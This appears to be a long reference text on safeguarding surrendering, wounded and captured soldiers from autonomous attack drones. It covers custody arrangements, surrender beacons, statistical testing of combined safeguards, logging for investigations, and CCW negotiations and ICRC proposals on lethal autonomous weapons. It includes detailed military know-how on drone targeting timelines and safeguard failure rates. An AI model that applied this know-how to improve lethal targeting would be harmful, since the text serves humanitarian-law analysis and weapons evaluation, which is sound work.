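The table assumes that the robot sets out at once and that its camera replaces the drone when it arrives.

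| Arrangement | Robot meets him after | He reaches the lines after | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He waits and walks back with the robot | 36 minutes | 72 minutes | 3 |
| He and the robot walk towards each other | 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 2 |
| He follows drones, with no robot | – | 36 minutes | 3 |

Someone who can walk reaches the robot fastest by meeting it halfway. A man with a broken leg has to wait for it, and it must be able to carry him. If an officer in the command post takes 10 minutes to send the robot, the wait rises to 46 minutes and the force needs a fourth drone.

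A gap between drones is dangerous because a surrendering person cannot tell whether the next one has come to guide them or to kill them. The replacement drone should therefore arrive before the first one leaves, although this overlap shortens the useful time of each. A military short of drones may object to using three on one prisoner. It could need fewer drones per prisoner if it collected several people at once or kept a robot close to the front.

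### Fire, language and missed alerts

A man who walks towards the enemy with his hands up may look like a deserter to his own side. At 5 kilometres an hour, he takes 6 minutes to cross 500 metres of open ground. Running at 4 metres a second, he would need about 2 minutes, but his captors might think he was attacking them. Jasutis and colleagues discuss a case in which 40 men surrender and 20 of them suddenly start running. The runners may be fleeing fire from their own forces, or they may have resumed fighting. How to interpret their running depends largely on whether anyone told them to walk.

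The drone operator can reduce this risk by choosing a route with cover and warning the receiving unit when the man has reason to run. The operator should also avoid mined ground. Jasutis and colleagues argue that people who surrender presumably have to obey only reasonable demands, and that captors cannot treat a refusal to walk into danger as a hostile act. If the man stops following the drone, the operator should therefore check for an obstacle before concluding that he has changed his mind about surrendering.

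A soldier can signal surrender by raising his hands, but spoken instructions such as "leave your vest here and go round the minefield" have to be in a language he understands. Ukraine's loudspeaker drones play recordings in Russian and Ukrainian, which may not help a foreign fighter or someone deafened by an explosion. Dropped cards with simple drawings would work for more people, provided they can see them. A live interpreter on the loudspeaker could also answer questions, but only if the drone has a microphone to pick them up.

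Alerts may also fail to arrive. Suppose four units around the man each have a 10 per cent chance of missing the message. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one unit misses it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, and sending the message twice would cut this to 4 per cent. But one jammer can block both messages to all four units.

Each unit that receives the alert should acknowledge it, and the operator should assume that any unit that doesn't may still fire. The surrendering person's route can then avoid that unit's area while someone tries to reach the unit by telephone or messenger. If the drone has lost its link, it can hold fire and store the person's position, but it can't protect the person from anyone else. It has to either leave the person alone and fly back to where it had a signal, or stay overhead in case another drone can relay the alert.

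### When no unit can come

When nobody can safely collect a surrendering person, a force may make them wait. Jasutis and colleagues cite New Zealand's military doctrine, which lets a unit require surrendering enemies to stay where they are until the fighting slackens or more troops arrive. The drone operator can direct the person to cover and drop water and bandages if the drone can carry them, but someone who is badly wounded may die while waiting.

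Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I covers people who are entitled to prisoner-of-war protection and have fallen into the enemy's power in "unusual conditions of combat". If evacuation remains impossible, their captors must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety.

Jasutis and colleagues illustrate the principle with a platoon that has sent 60 prisoners to a building 500 metres away with four guards. A battle begins and the commander needs the guards back. The guards may leave the prisoners but must not harm them, even though the prisoners may well rejoin the enemy. An air-warfare manual from Harvard University, which Jasutis and colleagues quote, similarly says that a unit that cannot escort surrendering personnel must release them without harm.

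It is less clear whether a man has fallen into the enemy's power when only a drone is present. Three men lying in front of a robot's machine gun probably have, but a man who raises his hands to a drone passing overhead may not have. An attacker might also deny that the conditions were unusual, because drone attacks are now so common. The man's surrender protects him from attack either way. These questions affect only whether the force must also take precautions for his safety as he leaves.

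In practice, those precautions have to include protecting him from the force's other drones, because he still matches their target profile. If he has 2 kilometres to walk at 5 kilometres an hour, the hold on attacking him has to follow him for 24 minutes. Once he is among his comrades, he will be impossible to pick out, and he may fight again.

Sparrow warns that soldiers who know a machine cannot take them prisoner might surrender to it for temporary safety. He thinks they would be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no human unit was nearby. Their enemies might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

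Requiring people to leave their weapons and equipment behind would make this tactic less attractive. The drone's recording would also help to distinguish a soldier who went home from one who soon shot at the drone's operators. Some released soldiers will still return to the fight. Article 41(3) accepts that risk for prisoners whom a patrol cannot evacuate, and nothing in its wording suggests that the rule is different when the patrol is a machine.

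### Surrender beacons

Sparrow considers having military units carry a device that sends an internationally agreed surrender signal on an agreed frequency. A weapon could detect the signal through smoke or darkness without interpreting anyone's posture, and nearby troops could learn the surrendering person's location from the same signal.

He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles. He thinks it a stretch to imagine every infantry unit carrying a beacon, let alone every soldier, and "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents would equip their members. Commanders may be a bigger obstacle than price, because they have little reason to give their own troops a device for surrendering, and some would confiscate it.

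Beacons would also be easy to misuse. Someone could feign surrender by pressing a button, leave a beacon switched on in an ammunition store, or broadcast a copied signal along a whole trench. Giving each beacon a unique code would expose obvious copies, but weapons would need an up-to-date list of codes, and a stolen beacon would still work. The signal could also show the surrendering person's own side where to aim.

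The larger difficulty is what happens to people without a working beacon. If 80 per cent of soldiers carry one, 90 per cent of the devices work, and 70 per cent of the people who need one are conscious and can reach it in time, only about half could signal. Sparrow notes that beacons would remove the need to recognise other signs of surrender only if states agreed that units without an active beacon remained lawful targets. He says this policy would be disastrous for anyone separated from a beacon, but accepts that it is open to argument because no system can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

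That policy would conflict with Article 41, which does not prescribe any equipment for expressing surrender. Beacons would be more useful as an extra trigger for the hold-fire default. A weapon would then not treat a missing beacon signal as a reason to attack someone who has his hands up or who is unconscious and cannot press the button.

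## Testing whether the safeguards work together

A military that uses several safeguards relies on at least one of them to protect anyone the others miss. Evaluators must therefore measure how often all of them fail for the same person, which testing each safeguard separately cannot show.

### When several checks miss the same person

Suppose an attack includes three checks: an operator confirms it, software holds fire at signs of surrender, and the target is verified again before impact. Each check misses 10 per cent of surrenders. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same surrendering soldier in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

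But all three rely on the drone's only camera. Suppose that in 5 per cent of cases smoke, darkness or a trench wall hides the signal from it completely. The three checks then fail together, and the total becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1 per cent

That is 51 surrendering soldiers in 1,000 instead of one. A fourth check of the same quality, using the same camera, would only reduce the figure to 5.0 per cent. If one of the original three checks had its own sensor, and that sensor still missed 10 per cent of surrenders when the camera was blind, the figure would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Adding a second sensor would therefore help much more here than adding another check on the same picture.

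The second sensor has to fail for different reasons than the first. A thermal camera would help in darkness and some smoke, but an overhanging trench roof hides a soldier from both cameras on the same drone. A second drone watching from the side might still see him.

Two reviewers can also make the same mistake. If both watch the same cropped video, neither sees what the crop leaves out. The second reviewer may also defer to the first after seeing that the first approved. They should decide separately, preferably from different images.

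Checking at different moments helps when an obstruction is temporary, since smoke that hides a soldier when the weapon is 300 metres away may have cleared by the time it is 150 metres away. But a check made before he surrenders cannot detect the surrender. Suppose that 60 per cent of surrenders happen after the operator's approval, when only one on-board check remains. Even if the camera always has a clear view, the checks miss 0.1 per cent of the earlier surrenders and 10 per cent of the later ones, or 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 per cent overall. Evaluators should therefore count only the checks made after the person's status has changed.

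Testers can measure how often the checks miss the same surrender by keeping each check running after another has stopped the attack. If two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 staged surrenders and their errors are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same surrenders. If both miss 60, the checks share a weakness, and the recordings of those 60 surrenders should help identify it.

Adding safeguards also increases the number of lawful attacks that are wrongly stopped. If three independent checks each wrongly stop 5 per cent of lawful attacks, together they stop about 14 per cent. The total is lower if the checks tend to make the same mistakes, because three false alarms about the same fighter stop only one attack.

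### How many trials are enough?

If a weapon's failure rate is *r*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
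| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Each of these trials must include a person who is surrendering or appears incapacitated, because approaching an armed fighter tests only for false holds. If each trial takes ten minutes, one crew would need about 50 hours for 299 trials and about 500 hours, or roughly 12 working weeks, for 2,995.

Only trials of the whole system can demonstrate that the three checks fail independently of one another. A manufacturer might instead run 29 faultless trials of each check, conclude that each has a miss rate below 10 per cent, and multiply the results to claim a combined miss rate below 0.1 per cent. That would take 87 trials instead of 2,995, but it would assume independence without testing it.

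A good combat record can be just as misleading. Suppose a weapon has made 299 attacks without a known wrongful engagement. If 2 in 100 of its targets were surrendering, it encountered only about six surrenders. No failures in six cases would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the weapon fails to recognise fewer than 39 per cent of surrenders.

Combining trials from different conditions causes a similar problem. If only 10 of 299 faultless trials took place in the dark, those 10 show only that the failure rate in darkness is below 26 per cent. Someone who planned to use the weapon at night would need 299 faultless trials in the dark to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

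### Why staged trials may not represent combat

These calculations assume that the trials resemble the situations in which the military will use the weapon. An actor who knows that the drone is unarmed can raise both hands on cue and keep them up, but a frightened soldier may raise only one hand because the other is injured, or drop his rifle and curl up. Actors can lie still to imitate unconscious people, but they cannot safely reproduce severe wounds. Dummies can, though testers have to heat them so that they look like people on a thermal camera.

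Repeating a trial under the same conditions adds less evidence than the formula implies. If the same actor raises his hands 299 times in the same field, the testers learn mostly about that actor and that field. They need different people, clothing, terrain and approach angles.

Operators may also behave differently in tests. If half the videos show someone surrendering, they will be looking for it. To reproduce a surrender rate of 2 per cent, testers would have to mix 299 surrenders into a set of almost 15,000 videos. At 15 seconds each, the videos would take about 62 hours to watch, but several operators could split them into shifts.

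Evaluators could use videos to test whether a drone recognizes surrendering and wounded people. Videos cannot show whether the drone turns away in time, so evaluators could test that by flying unarmed drones, then run a smaller number of complete attacks with a live operator. Video from real combat would make the recognition test more realistic, provided that evaluators had access to the whole archive, including attacks that went wrong.

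Most published studies of these safeguards examine only one safeguard at a time. Neither Arkin's simulation of the ethical governor nor the experiments with cadets included people surrendering, and their results cannot be used to calculate how often an operator, a hold-fire rule and an abort would fail when used together in one weapon.

### Six situations to stage

A useful test set includes cases in which the safeguards are likely to fail. For each case, testers should also stage a similar scene in which the person remains a lawful target, because otherwise a drone that never attacked anyone would pass every test.

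| Situation | Protected person | Similar lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling casualty | Someone incapacitated by a simulated first strike crawls away as a second drone approaches | A fighter crawls to a firing position |
| One surrender in a group | One soldier in ten raises his hands while the others fire | One soldier in ten raises an arm to throw a grenade |
| Unfamiliar gesture | A soldier crosses his arms or holds up a cardboard sign | A soldier waves to his comrades |
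| Darkness and smoke | A soldier surrenders as smoke drifts past him at night | A fighter uses the same smoke as cover |
| Lost link | A soldier surrenders after jamming has cut off the operator | A soldier keeps firing after the link fails |
| Overloaded operator | One of ten requests in a minute shows a surrender | All ten requests show fighters |

Testers should keep some gestures secret from the developers, who might otherwise train the software to recognise the test gestures and little else. The tests should also cover the arrangements for taking people into custody. After some aborted attacks, testers can send the alert to real mortar and drone crews and see whether the crews hold fire until someone reaches the surrendering person.

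Tests need to combine situations because the safeguards are supposed to compensate for one another. When smoke blocks the weapon's sensors, the weapon can refer the decision to the operator, and when jamming cuts off the operator, the software can take over. Testers have to stage smoke and jamming together to find out what happens when neither the operator nor the software can be relied on. The six situations form 15 pairs, which would require 4,485 trials at 299 each. A team that cannot run that many should start with the pairs its own forces are most likely to encounter.

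### What to record

Testers should report wrongful engagements as a share of the protected people whom the weapon encountered. Dividing by all attacks would make the weapon look safer if many of those attacks involved no protected people. An attack on a protected person still counts as wrongful if the weapon misses by accident, because the safeguards failed to prevent the attack.

The rate of false holds should be measured as the share of lawful targets that the safeguards wrongly stop the weapon from attacking. It also helps to count holds that an operator lifts within seconds separately from those that make the military miss the chance to attack, because commanders will tolerate far more of the brief ones.

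The time to abort starts when the sign of surrender or injury becomes visible and ends when the weapon can no longer hurt the person. Testers should report the slowest aborts as well as the average.

The "alerts answered" measure covers both requests to attack and instructions to hold fire. Testers should record the two separately, along with how long each answer took, because an unanswered request to attack leaves the person safe, but an unacknowledged instruction to hold fire may leave them in danger.

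Testers should publish the results for each situation separately, because a single overall score can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose a weapon spares 98 per cent of people who raise their hands but only 30 per cent of those who are unconscious. If testers stage nine surrenders for every unconscious person, the overall score is about 91 per cent.

### Using UNIDIR's scenarios

Evaluators also need realistic operations in which to place these situations. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) provide some in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), the compendium contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They take place in a war between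 two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, or in a later conflict between Alpha and an armed group.

Each scenario describes a mission and several ways an autonomous weapon might carry it out. Users can then set conditions, such as the weather or the reliability of intelligence, to favourable, adverse or uncertain. A list of legal questions follows.

The Land-103 scenario is close to the trench example. Alpha's troops have to break through 500 metres of trenches and bunkers in the mountains. There are no civilians nearby, but fog limits visibility to several hundred metres. In one variant, the defenders may have a small medical post, with people who are hors de combat among the troops. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how the fog would affect the weapon's ability to identify such people. They also ask whether the weapon keeps reassessing people and can suspend the attack if they become hors de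 combat, and how the attacker would respect the ban on leaving no survivors when visibility is so poor.

Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting with the basic scenario and gradually adding complications. Suppose an evaluator adds fog that reduces the example drone's camera range to 200 metres. The drone would reach a soldier 8 seconds after first seeing him, but the operator needs 15 seconds to decide. Circling further away would give the operator time, but the drone would lose sight of the soldier. Electronic interference, another variable in the scenario, could then cut the operator off altogether. The evaluator has found a shared failure without a test flight, and could require the drone not to attack people in fog that thick.

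Several other scenarios bear directly on surrender or wounds:

- NAVAL-201, an attack on a convoy, raises the possibility of shipwrecked people in the water, whom customary law protects along with the wounded. Users have to consider whether the weapon could find and assist them. An ordinary attack drone could do little more than report their position.
- NAVAL-203, an ambush among reefs, asks whether the weapon can recognise acts of surrender and break off, and whether testers have tried it in similarly cluttered waters.
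- LAND-152, a strike on a meeting of insurgent leaders, includes the same question about surrender, in a neighbourhood full of civilians.
- LAND-155, an assault on a hideout in caves, lists poor assessment of damage after a strike as a risk. This makes re-attack especially dangerous, since nobody may be able to see who is already wounded.

In LAND-151, a sniper is firing from a building. The first question is whether the weapon targets the sniper or his location. If it targets the location, it may keep firing at the window after he has collapsed behind it.

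Evaluators will have to add some questions themselves. The questions for Land-102, an attack on a supply convoy, cover whether the weapon can detect people who are hors de combat. Unlike those for Land-103, they don't cover whether it keeps reassessing these people during the attack. Land-109 concerns small groups crossing a mountain pass in snow and high winds. Its questions cover herders and other civilians but not soldiers who collapse from cold, which could easily happen there.

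UNIDIR says the compendium provides questions but no answers. Users must supply the weapon's technical details, their own military doctrine and rules of engagement, and all the legal conclusions. A tabletop exercise can produce a requirement, such as a minimum visibility for attacks on people, but only trials can show how often the weapon meets it.

One of the general questions Persi Paoli and colleagues ask is whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon with the same intended effect. Evaluators could test this by having human pilots fly the same staged attacks and comparing the miss rates. A miss rate of 5 per cent would look poor if the pilots missed 1 per cent, but good if they missed 20 per cent.

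### What a legal review can establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers carry out this review with help from engineers and military staff. The reviewers can conclude that a weapon is unlawful in every use, or that forces may use it under certain conditions. They cannot approve a particular strike in advance, because whether it is lawful depends on who is there and what the attacker should have recognised.

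Reviewers can use test results to set conditions on a weapon's use. If a weapon passed 299 trials in daylight but only 10 in darkness, they could approve attacks on people by day and forbid them at night. In several of its scenarios, UNIDIR asks how far developers have designed, trained and tested each of the weapon's functions for compliance with the law. It would be good for reviewers to assess each function too, because a drone can identify tanks accurately and still fail to spare the crew climbing out.

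A later change calls for a new review if it could alter the weapon's lawful uses or undermine the evidence behind the approval. Examples include:

- retraining the recognition software or raising the probability of surrender at which it holds fire;
- fitting a different camera, or a larger warhead that the drone has to steer further away from people;
- adding people to a target profile that previously covered only vehicles;
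- letting the drone continue after a lost link when it previously turned back; and
- giving one operator the work that four operators did in the trials.

The last change involves no new hardware or software, so a review that looks only at the drone could easily miss it.

Frequent software updates make this testing expensive. In principle, 299 faultless trials apply only to the version that testers flew, so a military that updated its drones monthly would need new trials each month. A cheaper approach is to run each version on a large set of recorded approaches and repeat the flights when its decisions change. Some of those recordings should stay hidden from the developers, for the same reason as the secret gestures. Software that keeps learning in the field is harder to test, because within a week it may behave differently from the reviewed version. For attacks on people, the simplest solution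 is to disable that learning.

### The records an investigation needs

When a drone kills someone who may have been surrendering, investigators have to reconstruct what its sensors could detect and who could have stopped the attack. In scenarios such as Land-102, NAVAL-203 and LAND-152, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how the weapon's selection or classification of targets is documented, so that the state can investigate alleged violations.

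For each attack, the log should contain:

- the software version, target profile and operating limits;
- the images from the approach, with the signs that the software detected and its level of certainty;
- the picture that the operator saw, the operator's decision and the time of each;
- the state of the radio link and any command to abort; and
- messages about earlier strikes or surrenders nearby, including who acknowledged them.

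All the clocks have to agree. If the operator's clock is 3 seconds ahead of the drone's, an approval that came just before a soldier raised his hands may appear to have come afterward.

A one-way drone has to send its log while it flies. Sending one compressed 50-kilobyte image each second requires a link of 400 kilobits a second and adds up to 1 megabyte over a 20-second approach. A jammer may block that link, and the missing logs will then come disproportionately from attacks in which the operator could not intervene, which most need investigation. If 600 of 1,000 drones lose their links, clean records from the other 400 are weak evidence of what happened to the people whom the 600 attacked. Investigators should report those cases as unknown and look for other evidence, such as video from an observer drone.

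The unit that carried out the attack should not be able to edit or delete the log, so another headquarters needs to receive a copy. Investigators also shouldn't wait for complaints, because someone killed alone in a trench may leave nobody to complain. They can review a random sample of attacks, including some in which the software reported nothing unusual, because the log will usually record a missed surrender as an ordinary attack on a lawful target.

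## What UN texts and national policies require

Binding law forbids attacks on people who are hors de combat but requires almost none of the safeguards described so far. A UN expert group has agreed on non-binding wording that covers some of them. Others appear only in proposals that states have not accepted.

### What already binds states

Common Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which applies in civil wars, prohibits violence against people who have laid down their arms or can no longer fight because of wounds or sickness. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on people hors de combat (out of the fight) in wars between states. Türkiye, the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not ratified that Protocol, but customary law binds them to the same ban.

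These rules specify a result but not a method. A force complies if it spares a surrendering soldier, whether an operator or software noticed him. No rule explicitly requires a drone to hold fire by default or have a link to an operator. A state that fielded a drone without these safeguards would break the law if the drone killed someone whose surrender the attacker should have recognised. It might break the law even before such a killing if "the circumstances" in Article 41 include the choice of weapon.

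### The expert group's draft of December 2025

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the treaty has 128 states parties, which act by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2023, according to a meeting report by the United Nations (2025), the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether that instrument would be a treaty.

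The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version of 26 November 2024 and revisions in March, May and September 2025. In mid-2025 he asked delegations whether humans could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The answer matters greatly to surrendering soldiers, because a judgement that ends at launch cannot take account of a soldier who raises his hands as the weapon approaches.

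The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, was provisional, and according to its opening lines nothing had consensus until everything did. It would prohibit making civilians the object of an attack by an autonomous weapon, but it contains no equivalent sentence about people who are surrendering, wounded or captured. Combatants appear only in an old general clause that protects them and civilians under custom, humanity and the public conscience where no treaty applies.

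Attacks on these people remain unlawful despite the omission, because the draft permits autonomous weapons only in accordance with international humanitarian law, which protects people hors de combat. But an engineer or officer who used the draft as a checklist would find no item about them. The table compares the draft's measures with binding law.

| Safeguard | Binding law | December 2025 draft |
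|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | No set limits | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Human confirmation | Not required | Not required, though a human must assess the legal obligations |
| Hold-fire default | No device required, but attacking a recognisable surrender is illegal | No equivalent |
| Re-verification and abort | Duty to cancel some attacks | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |
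| Controls on re-attack | Ban on attacking incapacitated people | No equivalent |
| Custody | Duties towards prisoners, including release if evacuation is impossible | No equivalent |
| Testing | Legal review of new weapons, for parties to the Protocol | Legal review, plus testing that includes realistic simulations |

Under the measure on stopping an attack, States should ensure that users can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism. The "and/or" weakens the measure because either feature is enough. A drone with a ten-minute self-destruct timer and no abort would satisfy the measure but still kill the soldier in the running example, who surrenders 8 seconds before impact.

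The draft gives no figures for its operating limits. A commander who let a weapon operate for six hours over a collapsing trench would have limited its duration, even though nearly half the soldiers there might be hors de combat by the end. The draft separately prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects in attack users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This prohibition might apply to the commander if "effects" include the deaths of people who surrender, but the draft does not define the word.

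Another prohibition covers weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with" humanitarian law. It would rarely stop anyone from buying a drone that cannot recognise raised hands as a sign of surrender, because the drone could still be used lawfully against an empty radar station.

One measure would have gone much further by calling on states to limit these weapons to a defined perimeter and restrict their use to "military objects". Read literally, this would have ruled out targeting people at all, since a soldier is not an object. However, the stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, so a state that wanted to attack infantry could have argued that the drafters never meant to rule out such attacks.

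### What changed before the group adopted its report

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September. The restriction to military objects was gone by July. The ICRC objected to its removal in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), adding that the restriction had already appeared in a version of May 2025. During the final session, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the group to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the ICRC thought gave concrete guidance on the scale of an operation. The limit does give such guidance for a swarm over a trench, because a cap on attacks also caps how many surrendering soldiers the swarm can kill.

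The chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters in the revision of 3 September. According to an automatic transcript of a session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland said the remaining text was already the minimum it needed.

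The group made further cuts before it finished. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

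Several of these deletions affect safeguards for surrendering people. A hold-fire default has to be part of the design because an operator cannot add one in the field. The trials described earlier would measure reliability, and investigators need a traceable record to determine why a drone killed a man with his hands up. States can still require all of this, but critics of states that don't will have less in the report to quote.

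The group adopted the report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. The chair presented it days later at a meeting whose transcript appears under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to his summary, it contains a definition, prohibitions and regulations based on humanitarian law, and measures on risk reduction and responsibility. It also requires control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict".

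Neither his summary nor the Human Rights Watch account mentions a provision on people hors de combat. This is only weak evidence that the final report lacks one, since a short summary could leave it out. If the report does lack one, the protection of surrendering soldiers depends on its general references to the law.

### Who counts as a "specific group of targets"

The group spent much of its last day on the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, a drone that can attack on its own is an autonomous weapon even if a unit's procedures require an operator to confirm every strike.

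The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". A weapon that searches for anything in the category "enemy soldier" and selects whom to attack falls within the definition. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. His explanation implies that a weapon sent against such a formation may fall outside the definition, in which case no measure that depends on the definition would apply to it.

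This distinction works badly for people, though it makes sense for a column of tanks. Suppose an officer identifies a platoon of 30 soldiers and sends a swarm against it. At the rate assumed earlier, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 will be hors de combat ten minutes later. No human will have looked at that soldier since the officer sent the swarm. Article 41 still protects him, but because a human selected the platoon, the expert group's wording on control, limits and deactivation might not apply to the weapon that kills him.

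### How much control the wording demands

Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgement and control". In the final session the chair changed the order to "control and human judgement", and Türkiye was still using that phrase on the last day. Israel supported the change. In another session of the United Nations talks, its delegate said the older phrase could suggest ongoing human control while a weapon operates. In Israel's view, humans can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters and the decision to activate it.

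Türkiye recorded a similar reading before the adoption. It said that the references to control and human judgement do not create standards beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood "must" in the text as reflecting only obligations each state already has. Because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it said it would carry out legal reviews according to its own obligations.

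Singapore objected to a proposed phrase under which humans would "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air defence system when threats arrive within seconds. The example is fair for missile defence, but it gives no reason to drop the requirement for a drone that takes 13 minutes to reach a trench. A text could easily set different rules for the two.

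The ICRC partly agrees with these states. It told the session that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require humans to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack and to put their legal judgements into effect. The disagreement is therefore more about what users must be able to prevent than about whether they must control the weapon directly. If a commander sets only a time limit and a boundary, nothing prevents the weapon from killing a soldier who surrenders within those limits. Reliable on-board software that broke off the attack would prevent that death with no human involved at that moment.

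Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" could make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC said that every measure was necessary, even if the details varied, and that militaries already apply them to existing weapons. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, so under its view a commander could accept the list and still decide that a particular attack needs no way to deactivate the weapon.

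### The ICRC's two proposals

In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC accepted the draft report as a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but wanted two additions. The first would prohibit any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

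One of the ICRC's reasons is that it finds it difficult to envisage a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against "wounded, sick or surrendering combatants". It adds that armed groups might acquire or modify the weapons, and that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

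The first proposal would protect a soldier in a trench more than any safeguard in this reference, because it would make the example drone illegal whether or not anyone recognised his surrender. It would also restrict the military the most, since these weapons could not be used against soldiers who are still fighting either.

If the definition depends on capability, as the chair reads it, a drone that can find and attack people alone remains an autonomous weapon even when its operator confirms each strike. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people. A state that wanted to keep such drones with human confirmation might therefore have to remove the autonomous mode rather than just switch it off in the settings. That would help protect surrendering people, because a unit under pressure can switch the mode back on.

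Neither proposal protects the crew climbing out of the burning tank in the earlier example, because the weapon responds to the tank, which is still a military objective by nature.

### A proposal to treat surrender recognition as a legal safeguard

The Human Flag Association, a private organisation that advocates surrender recognition, submitted a working paper (WP.3) to the expert group in 2026. Its founder, Nardacci, makes the case at length in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026). He distinguishes safeguards that a company adopts as policy, and can drop, from those that help a force meet legal duties. He puts surrender recognition in the second category and uses the term for any technical means of identifying signs of surrender, flagging ambiguous cases, stopping automatic escalation or referring the case to a human.

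He argues that if a military deliberately leaves out a safeguard it could have built, the decision may deserve legal scrutiny, though he does not claim that the law already requires any particular design. To judge what a military could have built, he suggests checking how mature the sensors and software are, whether suitable training data exist, whether testers can validate the results independently, and whether the system works fast enough for the weapon's decision cycle. To meet his standard for maturity, developers should have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment.

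In one of his scenarios, a surveillance drone classifies people in a city. A fighter raises his hands, but the people who specified the software included no category for surrender, so it labels him "still present in threat zone". An operator relies on the label and decides to approve an attack without the information that the fighter was surrendering.

As noted earlier, a military worried about prosecution might prefer a weapon that records no surrenders. It would gain much less from that choice if, as Nardacci argues, leaving out the detector were itself suspect. He suggests that a commander who authorised a weapon without one might have failed to take "necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent crimes, the standard in the law of command responsibility. He traces that doctrine partly to Article 28 of Additional Protocol I, but that article concerns medical aircraft, and the relevant provisions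 are Articles 86 and 87.

His argument has gaps. He draws on the duty in Article 57 to take feasible precautions, but the part he relies on concerns incidental harm, and a surrendering soldier whom a drone attacks is its target. He also argues that machines may act within milliseconds or a few seconds, too fast for human assessment, so built-in recognition may be the only safeguard that works in time. This is true of ships' close-in guns and the last seconds of a drone's approach. But a slow drone that circles before attacking also leaves enough time for a human to assess the target, so the case for recognition software should not be used to justify removing the operator.

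A maturity test could also be too easy to pass. If reviewers treated surrender recognition as a single capability, they might pass a detector that missed most unconscious people. The scrutiny he proposes would need to apply to each protected condition separately.

### What individual states have said

Russia, the United Kingdom and China spoke about the experts' report at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, but none mentioned surrendering or wounded people. These were short statements about the next mandate, so the omission is little evidence of how their forces would treat such people.

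Russia told the meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It considers human control important for compliance but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also believes that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. Under this position, a force could use a hold-fire default, human confirmation or neither, as long as it claimed to control the weapon.

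China said it supports the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to all, but neither position commits it to a particular safeguard.

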